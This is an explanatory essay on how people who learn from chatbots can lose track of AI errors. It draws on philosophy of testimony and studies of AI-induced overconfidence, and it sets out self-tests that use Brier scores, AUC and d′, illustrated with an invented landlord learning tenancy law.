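# Learning from AI while keeping the ability to notice when it is wrong

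## What it means to depend on an AI for what you know

Today's chatbots answer typed questions using large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and generate answers piece by piece. People use them to look up single facts and, increasingly, to learn whole subjects, such as a programming language or a branch of law. Someone who learns this way comes to believe many things mainly because they appeared in a model's output. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for holding a belief on the strength of a source whose reasons one cannot check. Such dependence is much older than computers, and nearly everything most people know about medicine or history involves it. With a chatbot, though, the learner has far less evidence for judging the source.

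Language models' errors are hard to detect, partly because the models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

Suppose a new landlord in a fictional city is studying tenancy law with a chatbot. She asks about deposits and reads that the deposit remains the tenant's money until the landlord can justify a deduction, that ordinary wear doesn't justify one, and that dated photographs from the first day settle most disputes. All of this is correct in her city. The answer then gives the city's deadline for returning a deposit as 45 days, but the ordinance allows only 21. The false sentence is written as neatly as the true ones, and she copies all four points into her notes.

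### Believing on someone else's evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it takes long training to understand.

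Hardwig's analysis involves an expert, A, who has good reasons to believe a claim, and a layperson, B, who lacks those reasons but has good reasons to believe that A has them. He argues that this can make B's belief in the claim rational, even if B could never carry out A's inquiry and might not understand its results. B's reasons are unusual, however, because they are all about A. Learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim itself, and a chain of people deferring to one another is sound only if it ends with someone who holds that evidence. B therefore needs grounds for thinking that A has done the necessary work.

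The invented landlord would have such grounds if she asked a housing solicitor. Solicitors train and sit examinations, and a careful one reads the ordinance before advising. A chatbot that answers from its training alone hasn't looked anything up. Its answer may come from people who read her city's ordinance or from people who read another city's, and she has no way to find out which.

### The cues people use, and what a chatbot does to them

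People rarely trace the evidence for what they are told, and judge the speaker instead. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that these mechanisms make trust possible. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust in general.

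On their account, a reliable informant has to be both competent and benevolent, and listeners look for signs of both. One sign is track record; even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. Another is what the speaker gains if the listener believes her and what she loses if she turns out to be wrong. Their example is Joan, who is trustworthy on Japanese prints but less so when she is selling one. A third is hesitation; even small children notice that people assert some things more strongly than others. Listeners also notice when a claim conflicts with what they already believe. If you believe that Gil is a doctor and somebody tells you he is 22, you have to give up one or the other.

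With a chatbot, track record is the first check to be lost. The landlord has asked hers dozens of questions but never learned whether most of the answers were right, and the ones she could verify were the easy ones. Sperber and colleagues observe that setting trust topic by topic takes effort and that people often rely on a general impression instead. A chatbot encourages this because it answers questions about contract law, cookery and her city's bylaws in the same voice.

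Someone who relies on an AI also can't judge a claim by what its source has at stake. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026), a theoretical paper on science education, describes a language model's answer as coming from more sources than the model can name, with no communicator whose interests a reader could weigh and no reputation riding on the particular claim. The company behind the chatbot has a reputation, but it hardly depends on the 45-day figure. Hardwig allowed laypeople one respectable way to resist an expert, by showing that the expert was biased or acting in bad faith. The landlord can suspect the company of wanting to please her, but that suspicion applies equally to all four sentences in her notes.

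Models readily produce phrases such as "probably" and "this may vary", which they learned from human writing. But people use such words fairly consistently and models likely do not, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models put uncertainty into words. Someone used to hearing hesitation in people will listen for it in a chatbot too, and may wrongly assume that an answer given without hesitation is reliable.

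References let a listener trace a claim back to whoever first established it, but they too are easy to imitate. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, the latest from October 2025. Among answers containing something a user could check, 31.9 percent invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33 percent contained a written web address. The saved records may lack some sources that users saw on screen, so the true gap is probably smaller. Users visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of these exchanges. Some of the others may have checked elsewhere without saying so in the chat.

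Contradiction remains the most useful sign of error when someone learns from an AI, though it is weaker than it was with other sources. A web search returns several documents, so the reader can see where they disagree. A chatbot typically merges its material into a single account, which may hide disagreements among the underlying texts. The reader can still notice when that account conflicts with what she already believes, but only if she has relevant beliefs.

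One could object that people are harder to fool than all this implies. Kubsch considers a version of this objection from Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance* and holds that people are, if anything, too reluctant to believe what others tell them. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers but denies that it applies to AI. A person whose confidence proves unfounded suffers for it over time, which is why confidence carries information. Training that rewards what readers prefer produces the confident manner without that penalty. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, gives a further reason to accept Kubsch's reply. Defending the theory of epistemic vigilance against criticism from Kourken Michaelian, he argues that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. If he is right, much of the safety of human testimony comes from speakers expecting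 their listeners to catch them out, and one landlord's wariness puts no such pressure on a model that has already been trained.

### Why fluent text feels true

Psychologists call a related weakness the illusory truth effect. People judge a statement more likely to be true when they have encountered it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Hasher and colleagues published in 1977. College students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions held two weeks apart. Some statements recurred across sessions while others appeared only once, and the repeated ones became more credible to the students. Later work found that a single earlier exposure is enough. The usual explanation is that familiar statements take less effort to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

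Knowing the truth does not fully protect people from believing a repeated falsehood. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, cites 2015 work by Fazio and colleagues in which repeating a statement made people believe it more, even when it contradicted what they already knew.

These experiments varied repetition, whereas a chatbot's text is easy to read because of its wording, so they support the worry about chatbots only by analogy. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* also cautions that most studies never tested whether repetition affects judgments of truth in particular or raises ratings of every kind, including liking. The analogy still seems reasonable given the wider research on processing ease, which Kubsch summarises as showing that people take a smooth, well-ordered presentation as a sign of competence within moments.

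[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The analogy is still a reasonable one, since Kubsch cites wider research in which people took a smooth, well-ordered surface for a sign of competence within moments."]

Kubsch also cites a 2007 finding by Tenney and colleagues that people prefer the more confident of two sources until an error shows that the confidence was unjustified. The invented landlord sees no error until a tenant moves out.

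*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an operations manager who drafts emails in Hebrew, has a language model translate them into Thai, and sends the translations to colleagues in Thailand. He cannot reliably tell whether the translation kept his tone or even his meaning, but the process is so easy that checking feels almost unnecessary.

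### The novice's circle

The manager could check the translation if he read Thai, but then he would not need it. Hardwig describes the same problem with doctors. A patient may suspect that his doctor is incompetent, but he would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm it. Every novice who learns from a chatbot has this problem, because checking an answer requires the knowledge the novice came to acquire.

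Kubsch thinks a learner can check an AI's claim without already knowing the right answer. The learner needs "anchors, not answers", meaning enough prior knowledge to see whether the claim fits or conflicts with it. In his example, a student asks why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. One wrong answer uses the work-energy theorem to attribute the lower bounces to gravity taking energy from the ball on the way up. A student who has never seen the correct explanation can still reject this one by working out that gravity returns all of that energy on the way down.

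That works in physics because the claims are logically connected. Some of tenancy law is too. The landlord can see why ordinary wear justifies no deduction, since the rent already pays for ordinary use. But nothing she knows makes a deadline of 21 days more sensible than one of 45, so she couldn't find the error by thinking carefully. When readers don't know enough to judge a claim, Kubsch recommends leaving it open and taking it to someone or something that can settle it. He acknowledges that researchers have yet to test vigilance as a measured disposition, especially where the AI is confidently wrong.

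### The case for deferring, and what it needs

None of this makes it foolish to defer to a chatbot. Hardwig regards the ideal of thinking everything through for oneself as romantic and harmful in practice, because a person who always tried to do so would end up with crude, untested and therefore less rational beliefs. Experts depend on others too. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. No single university or national laboratory could have run the experiment. If dependence ruled out knowledge, most of science would not count as knowledge. Hardwig holds that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layperson's own.

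An invented example shows how strong the argument for deferring is. Suppose the landlord has 100 questions, 80 about general principles and 20 about local rules. By guessing on her own, she would get 50 right. The chatbot gets all 80 general questions and 10 of the local ones right. If she always defers to it, she gets 90 right, 40 more than if she refuses to defer for the sake of intellectual independence.

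But instead of guessing, she could ask the city's housing office. If she knew that the errors were among the 20 local questions, she could take those there and rely on the chatbot for the rest. A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes does not help her do this, because it applies equally to all 100 answers. Hardwig himself says that where a layperson has no way of finding out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible". He expected this to be rare, since one can usually ask around. With a chatbot, the same difficulty arises within a single source, which may be expert on one question and not on the next, so the learner needs a way to tell where it is reliable.

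One way to state the condition is that the source must track the truth on the question, meaning that its answer would have been different if the facts had been different. If the city had set its deadline at 30 days, a solicitor who reads the ordinance would have answered 30, but the chatbot would still have answered 45 if it got that number from a pattern common to other cities. Such an answer can be correct by luck, but the landlord would have no more reason to rely on the next one.

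Asking a second chatbot does not clearly meet the condition. Sperber and colleagues note that agreement counts as evidence only when people reached their views independently, and two models may have learned from much of the same text. Kubsch adds that each such check produces another output that someone has to accept or reject.

### Confidence, accuracy and checking

The invented landlord can go wrong in several ways that need different remedies. Suppose she writes down how sure she is of each thing she has learned. She is well calibrated if her confidence matches her accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the claims she holds at 70 percent confidence are true. If months of fluent answers make her more confident while her accuracy stays the same, the gap between the two widens, which is called calibration drift.

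Error detection is the ability to tell a model's false answers from its true ones. If a chatbot gives a landlord three sound principles and one false deadline, rejecting all four does not show this ability. Good calibration does not guarantee it either. If she knows that half of the chatbot's answers to local questions are wrong and gives each a 50 percent chance of being right, she is well calibrated but still cannot tell which ones are false.

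Overreliance means accepting a model's wrong output when one's own judgment or a check would have done better. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as behaviour and distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone in a hurry may act on an answer she does not much trust. In experiments with wrong AI advice, researchers can observe behaviour more directly than trust.

Saturation is the point where a model has run out of reliable knowledge on a question but keeps answering as fluently as before. Research papers usually use the term "knowledge boundaries". In the landlord's conversation, the model reached that point just before the sentence about the deadline. Abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know", would have been better there. It is uncommon partly because of how developers train and test models.

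The remaining terms concern what the landlord can do about it. Friction is a step deliberately added before a person accepts an answer, to make them think or check. For instance, she might check each deadline on the city's website before entering it in her calendar. The website would also give her ground-truth feedback, which means learning from a source other than the model whether its answer was right. Without that check, she would learn of a mistake only on day 22, from a former tenant. Her unassisted performance is what she can do without the AI, such as when a tenant stops her on the stairs to ask about the deposit.

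## Measure whether your confidence still matches your accuracy

Learners are unlikely to notice their confidence drifting away from their accuracy, because nothing in their conversations with an AI shows it. To detect the drift, they have to answer questions with known answers, write down how likely they think each of their answers is to be right, and repeat the exercise after a period of AI use.

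### Setting up the test

The hypothetical landlord needs about 200 questions on her city's tenancy law, with answers from the ordinance or the housing office, not from a chatbot. Someone else should write the questions, because she would learn the answers by looking them up. The questions should include dull local details such as deadlines and fees, since both she and the chatbot would score misleadingly well on a test of general principles. Short-answer questions work better than true-or-false ones, where guessing gets half of them right and a confidence rating below 50 percent makes no sense.

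She draws 50 questions at random and answers them with the chatbot switched off. Beside each answer she writes the probability that it is right, from 0 to 100 percent. She waits until she has finished to mark them, because seeing early results would change her later ratings. Then she draws 50 more and answers those with the chatbot open, rating her final answers. After three months she repeats both halves with the remaining 100 questions. The draws have to be random because a harder second set would lower her score and look like drift.

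She needs both halves because she has to judge answers she produced with the chatbot when she is at her desk, and her own memory when she is on the stairs with a tenant. She might do the first well and still think she remembers far more than she does.

### Scoring it

The overconfidence gap is simple to compute:

overconfidence gap = mean confidence − proportion correct

Suppose the landlord's confidence ratings average 60 percent in her first test without the chatbot, and she gets 29 of 50 questions right, or 58 percent. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy is 2 points. Three months later her ratings average 80 percent and she gets 31 right, or 62 percent, so the gap is 18 points. Her accuracy has risen by only 4 points, while her confidence has risen by 20.

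The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, looks at the answers one at a time. Confidence becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A 90 percent rating scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the score sharply. Someone who rates every answer at 50 percent scores 0.25 no matter how many are right. If the landlord had given every question in a test the same rating, her score would have gone from 0.244 on the first test to 0.268 on the second. She would then have scored better on the second test by rating every answer at 50 percent, even though she got more answers right than on the first.

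You can have a gap of zero and still not know which answers to doubt. The invented chatbot got 90 of 100 questions right, and all 10 of its mistakes were among the 20 questions about local rules. If the landlord copies its answers and rates every one at 90 percent, her gap is zero and her Brier score is 0.09, but the wrong answers have the same rating as the right ones. If she instead gives the 80 general answers 100 percent and the 20 local ones 50 percent, her average is still 90 percent and her gap is still zero, but her Brier score falls to 0.05, and she knows which 20 answers to check with the housing office.

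Psychologists call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones sensitivity, and they distinguish it from bias, a general tendency to give confidence ratings that are too high or too low. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that monitor themselves, takes the same distinction from Fleming and Lau (2014) and warns that researchers who don't separate the two will confuse different sources of error. When you rate a chatbot's answers, sensitivity is close to the ability to detect its errors.

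A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one. The landlord's uniform ratings give 0.5 and her divided ones give 0.94. As a simpler check, she can compare her average confidence on right answers with her average on wrong ones. The Brier score also depends on how many answers were right, which is why 0.09 looks respectable in the example. She should therefore compare Brier scores only between tests of similar difficulty.

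### How much 50 questions can tell her

A score of around 60 percent on 50 questions has a 95 percent margin of about 14 points either way, because luck affects which questions are drawn. When the landlord's measured gap was 2 points, her true gap could have been anywhere from −12 to 16. When it was 18 points, her true gap could have been anywhere from 4 to 32. That second range is entirely above zero, so the later test is decent evidence that she is overconfident now.

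We can be less sure that she has drifted. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy grew by 16 points, but both tests contribute error, so the margin of error on that growth is about 19 points. Her confidence clearly rose, but her accuracy may have risen by as much as 23 points, which would have justified the extra confidence. With 200 questions in each test, the margin would shrink to about 10 points, small enough to detect a drift of 16. Someone who trains others can collect enough answers sooner by pooling the trainees' results. Twenty trainees with 50 questions each produce 1,000 answers, although these give less information than 1,000 independent ones because answers from the same person tend to be wrong together.

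Sensitivity is even harder to estimate. With about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the landlord would need an AUC of roughly 0.67 to rule out chance.

### What people estimated after using ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), later published in a journal as *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, reports a large-scale version of this test. In the first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, which require no knowledge of law. A chat window beside each problem gave access to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had answered correctly.

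This study had no control group of its own, so the researchers compared the scores with those of 3,543 people who had done the same problems unaided for an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. The ChatGPT users averaged 12.98 correct answers out of 20, about three and a half more than the unaided group's 9.45 but slightly fewer than the 13.65 GPT-4o averaged alone. The ChatGPT users thought they had solved 16.50 on average, an overestimate of 3.5 problems, or nearly 18 percentage points, which is about the size of the landlord's second gap.

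The second study, with 452 people, added an unaided group and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Mean score (of 20) | Mean estimate | Overestimate | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 | 82 | 77 | 0.62 |
| Second study, ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 86 | 83 | 0.62 |
| Second study, no AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 78 | 73 | 0.61 |

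The people without AI overestimated themselves by just as much. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 problems and estimates by 3.5, so the gap between them barely changed. Public accounts of the research have tended to miss this. *AI makes us overestimate our knowledge and performance*, an opinion piece from the Boston radio station WBUR, says that using AI diminishes people's ability to assess themselves, but doesn't mention that the unaided group overestimated too. The first study offers some support for that claim, since the researchers estimated from a statistical model that ChatGPT users' upward bias was about twice that of Jansen's participants. But Jansen's participants came from a different study. The second study's comparison deserves more weight because it recruited both groups for the same experiment, and it found no clear difference in bias.

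One worrying result in the table is that ChatGPT users in the second study were more confident in their wrong answers than unaided people were, averaging 83 out of 100 compared with 73. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy stayed the same because the ChatGPT users also had more right answers. But people decide answer by answer whether to check, and they have less reason to check a wrong answer when they feel surer of it.

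Sensitivity was low in every group. An AUC of 0.62 is better than chance, but confidence ratings for right and wrong answers still overlap heavily at that level. Fernandes and colleagues also report that 36 of the 246 people in the first study had ratings that separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With only 20 answers per person, though, some people would score that low through bad luck alone.

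ChatGPT changed who misjudged themselves. Without AI, weaker performers tend to have less insight into their own skill and overestimate it most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Among the ChatGPT users, a general tendency to overestimate was enough to explain the estimates. One likely reason is that ChatGPT brought many people to similar scores, and many of them let it do the work. In the first study, 145 of the 246 participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the problem and taking the answer.

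Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher on a questionnaire overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. In the second study they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". That claim is too strong for these data. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 percent of the differences between people, and the literacy scores were self-ratings, so people who overrate their own logic may also overrate their grasp of AI. Still, the results give no reason to think that a course on how language models work could replace the landlord's test.

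The results also depend on the model. GPT-4o got about two thirds of the problems right. If a stronger model had raised the group's average to 19, the same estimate of 17 would have been too low.

### The older finding about internet searches

Search engines raised a similar worry years before chatbots did. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who had searched online for explanations to one set of questions then rated their own knowledge of unrelated questions more highly than people who had not searched. The searchers seemed to count what they could find online as something they knew.

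The act of searching online was apparently enough to make people rate their own knowledge higher. *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015), from the public radio station WVTF, describes how Fisher ruled out several simpler explanations. People who had actively searched still rated their knowledge higher when he checked that both groups used the same web page, when he asked explicitly about their own knowledge, and when a filter kept every relevant result from showing up. The effect appeared even for questions with no answer online, such as how wheat fields affect the weather.

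Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, point out that Fisher's team never scored anyone's answers, so the searchers' higher ratings did not prove that they were overestimating themselves. Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write answers to questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes, some with the internet and some without. Raters scored the answers on a scale up to 7, and the researchers subtracted each score from the writer's confidence on a similar scale. After writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.55 points when they had used the internet and by 0.25 when they had not. The difference is small, and its reported p-value of 0.035 matches a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one.

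In the same experiment, participants' confidence ratings became more accurate when they saw the scoring rubric beforehand. This suggests that part of the apparent overconfidence came from people judging themselves by a looser standard than the raters used. So before the landlord rates her answers, she should decide whether "about three weeks" counts as correct for a deadline of 21 days.

Other researchers have mostly confirmed the original effect. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated it in four experiments in which people who searched for explanations rated themselves higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of how doctors assess themselves, lists several more supporting studies, but also work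 by Ferguson and colleagues that failed to replicate the finding.

Speed may be part of the cause. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment in which Google's results took 25 seconds to appear. People who used this slow version were no more confident in their knowledge than people who had not used Google. The delay gave them time to search their own memory first, and perhaps notice that the answer was not there. Chatbots also answer within seconds, so they plausibly create the same illusion, though these experiments tested search engines.

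Fisher's questions asked for explanations, and people are especially poor at judging how well they can explain things. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People overestimate many kinds of knowledge, but the error can be larger for knowledge of how something works. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a study of the illusion, notes that researchers disagree about its causes. One possible cause is that explanations have no fixed end point, so a person can stop at a sketch and feel finished. This fits what Mattes and Pieschl write about explanations. The landlord may think she understands why ordinary wear justifies no deduction until she has to write down where wear ends and damage begins. A few of her test questions should ask for written explanations like this, with the scoring points fixed in advance.

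### Does AI push everyone towards overconfidence?

Some researchers think the harm is general. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use erodes self-monitoring and calibration. It proposes that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that would normally prompt a person, especially a novice, to check. This explanation is plausible, but the review set out to collect negative effects, so it was unlikely to give much space to studies that found none.

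Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that the claim is too crude because it does not distinguish between the quality of what people produce, how much they understand, how well calibrated they are and how highly they rate themselves. He says AI improves the product much faster than the understanding, and people then rate themselves by the product. People with other evidence of their ability, such as real expertise or outside feedback, should be less affected. The distinction is useful for thinking about the landlord, whose notes may improve for months while her memory of the ordinance does not.

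Koch's evidence is weaker than his distinctions. He presents the Fernandes research as showing that the self-assessment gap widens with AI, but the second study's unaided group doesn't support this. Koch also relies on *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), in which 249 people solved logic problems with advice from an AI system. People who overestimated their own competence relied on the advice too little. That shows overconfident people can make the opposite mistake from overreliance, but they were still overconfident. More surprisingly, people who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately and performed worse after a tutorial corrected their self-assessment, possibly because they now thought they were better than the system. So correcting someone's view of their own ability can backfire if they don't also learn how good the AI is.

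The second study by Fernandes and colleagues remains the best evidence that AI does not always make people more overconfident. People in that study overestimated themselves about equally with and without ChatGPT. But it covered only one model and one kind of puzzle, and the result could be different for someone learning an unfamiliar body of law.

### Why one session cannot show drift

The experiments above measured people within a single session. They can show that people are miscalibrated, and sometimes that AI affects their calibration, but only repeated measurement can reveal drift. A 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch describes, may show a first step towards drift. People's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and it stayed there after the AI was gone. Feedback during the task reduced the effect without removing it.

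Repeated measurements are scarce, though researchers have run a month-long study of people judging news. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, participants' belief that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 points. The researchers emphasise a fall in accuracy from 95.2 to 47.8 percent, but this compares the easiest problem with the hardest, not the first survey with the last, so it doesn't show a change over time. The surveys reached 21, 36 and 23 people, with some leaving and others joining between surveys. The researchers had no control group and ran no significance tests, and they call their findings exploratory.

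The landlord's own test lacks a control group too. Three months of study by any method might have raised her confidence. She can partly fix this by learning a second subject, such as building insurance, from a book over the same months and testing herself on it at the same times. If the gap grows equally in both subjects, the chatbot is probably not the main cause. If it grows only in tenancy law, she has some reason to suspect the chatbot, though the two subjects may differ in other ways.

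## Test whether you can spot errors with the AI switched off

A learner whose confidence matches her accuracy may still miss a false sentence. The hypothetical landlord might answer "21 days" when asked for the deposit deadline, yet fail to notice "45 days" in an otherwise accurate paragraph. To test whether she would notice such errors, she has to judge a mixture of true and false answers using only what she knows.

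### Building the test

She needs 100 short answers about her city's tenancy law, 80 true and 20 false, each making a single claim. As in the confidence test, a friend should collect them and check them against the ordinance. The chatbot's own mistakes make the best false answers, because she will meet them in practice and invented errors are often easier to spot. If the chatbot hasn't made enough mistakes, the friend can change one detail in a true answer and leave the rest unchanged.

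The friend splits the answers at random into two sets, each with 40 true answers and 10 false ones. The landlord judges one set now, with the chatbot, the browser and the ordinance closed, and marks each answer "accept" or "flag". Beside each flag she writes what she thinks is wrong. If she flags the 45-day deadline because she believes it should be 60, she has caught the error but still doesn't know the law. She shouldn't know how many answers are false, or she may keep flagging until she reaches ten. She judges the other set three months later.

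Anyone who gives this test to trainees has to make sure the AI is off. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had this problem while piloting an experiment on programmers. In their first pilot, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25 percent still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

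### Lost skill and lowered suspicion

Suppose the landlord's results look like this:

| | First test | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| False answers caught (of 10) | 7 | 4 |
| True answers wrongly flagged (of 40) | 4 | 2 |
| Correct judgments (of 50) | 43 | 42 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.39 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Her number of correct judgments barely changed, but she now accepts six of the ten false answers, up from three. She could have scored 40 by accepting every answer.

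This can happen in two ways. She may have lost skill, so that false answers no longer look very different to her from true ones. Or she may have become less suspicious, so that false answers still seem odd to her, but they have to seem odder before she objects. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, distinguishes the two by counting both the false answers she catches and the true ones she wrongly flags.

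The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader some amount of doubt. False answers cause more doubt on average, but the amount varies, and the theory treats it as following two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for true answers and one for false. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. The threshold is the amount of doubt at which the reader flags an answer. Both come from the two rates:

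d′ = z(share of false answers caught) − z(share of true answers wrongly flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of false answers caught) + z(share of true answers wrongly flagged)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50 percent gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers, and smaller shares give negative numbers. In most spreadsheets the function is NORM.S.INV.

In her first test, the landlord caught 70 percent of the false answers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the true ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, her d′ was 1.81. Three months later she caught 40 percent and wrongly flagged 5 percent, which give z-scores of −0.253 and −1.645 and a d′ of 1.39. Someone who flags true and false answers equally often has a d′ of 0. On the AUC scale used for confidence ratings, her d′ values correspond to about 0.90 and 0.84. Her threshold rose from 0.38 to 0.95.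 A threshold of 0 is midway between the two peaks, and a higher value means she accepts answers more readily.

So both her skill and her suspicion have fallen. If her d′ had stayed at 1.81 and she had only become less suspicious, she would have caught between five and six errors with two wrongful flags. She caught four, so each cause accounts for roughly half of the loss.

Lost suspicion and lost skill need different remedies. A reminder that one answer in five is false might restore her suspicion in a minute, but it would not restore her skill. With a d′ of 1.39, she would have to flag about eight true answers, up from four, to catch seven false ones again. To catch seven while flagging only four true ones, she has to relearn the ordinance.

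Being less suspicious isn't always a mistake either. If the landlord switched to a chatbot that was wrong once in 200 answers, most of her flags would waste her time. How readily she should flag answers depends on how often the source is wrong and how serious each kind of error is. Flagging a correct answer takes her two minutes on the city's website, and a missed deadline may cost her a penalty, so she should flag an answer even when she is only slightly suspicious.

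Ten false answers are very few, though. Each d′ in the table has a 95 percent margin of about 1 either way, and the fall of 0.41 has a margin of about 1.4. The landlord can't tell from these results whether she has lost any skill at all. She would need about twelve times as many answers in each test to detect a fall of this size, so with 50 she can detect only a collapse. A trainer can again do better, by averaging several people's changes. (If a person catches all of the false answers or none of them, z is infinite. The usual repair is to add half to the number of flags and one to the number of answers before computing each share.)

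### A month of judging news with GPT-4o

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published equivalent of this test. It followed 67 people from the United States and Britain for four weeks, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Participants judged news headlines paired with images. Half of the pairs were real and half were fabricated with AI.

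In each session, participants first judged four pairs alone. They then discussed each pair with a chatbot for up to nine exchanges and judged those pairs again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and could search Google, to argue people towards the correct answer. Finally, participants judged new pairs without the chatbot.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points on the pairs discussed. In 81 percent of the conversations that began with a wrong judgment, the participant changed it. But on the new pairs at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The researchers attributed this drop to fabricated items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news barely changed.

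Both tests behind the 15.3-point fall came just after participants had used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* is therefore wrong to describe it as a decline "compared to before the study started". The tests at the start of each session do allow that comparison, because participants took the first one before they had used the chatbot. Between that test and the one a month later, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. This is compatible with no lasting loss, but also with one as large as the fall in the headlines.

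Rani and colleagues infer from the smaller fall that people partly recovered between sessions, and that some of the decline after AI use came from short-term dependency or tiredness. But the loss just after AI use may not have been larger than the loss at the start. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, and a rough calculation from the reported errors puts the margin of error on that difference at about 12 points.

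#### Skill or suspicion?

The researchers suggest that participants who had learned to trust the chatbot may have stopped scrutinising suspicious items. Lowered suspicion should also raise accuracy on real news, because people who flag less make fewer wrongful flags. Suppose, with invented starting rates, that participants at first caught 75 percent of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the real items. Accuracy on fabrications fell by about 26 points over the month. If that fall came entirely from a higher threshold for flagging items, wrongful flags would have dropped to about 11 percent, and accuracy on real news would have risen by 19 points. The reported trend for real news is a fall of 3 points, with a margin of about 12.

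So the pattern looks more like lost sensitivity than a greater readiness to accept, at least at these starting rates. If participants had rarely flagged real news at the start, they would have had little room to improve, and lowered suspicion could explain more of the pattern. Rani and colleagues report accuracy, not d′, and each person judged only about two fabrications per test, far too few for individual scores.

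Even if sensitivity did fall, people may not have forgotten anything, because tired or bored people are also worse at telling true from false. The final judgments came at the end of a 40-minute session full of argument. This was also true in week 0, so tiredness can explain the decline only if the later sessions tired people more. They may have, because the task was no longer new and the final part had six items in weeks 2 and 4 instead of four.

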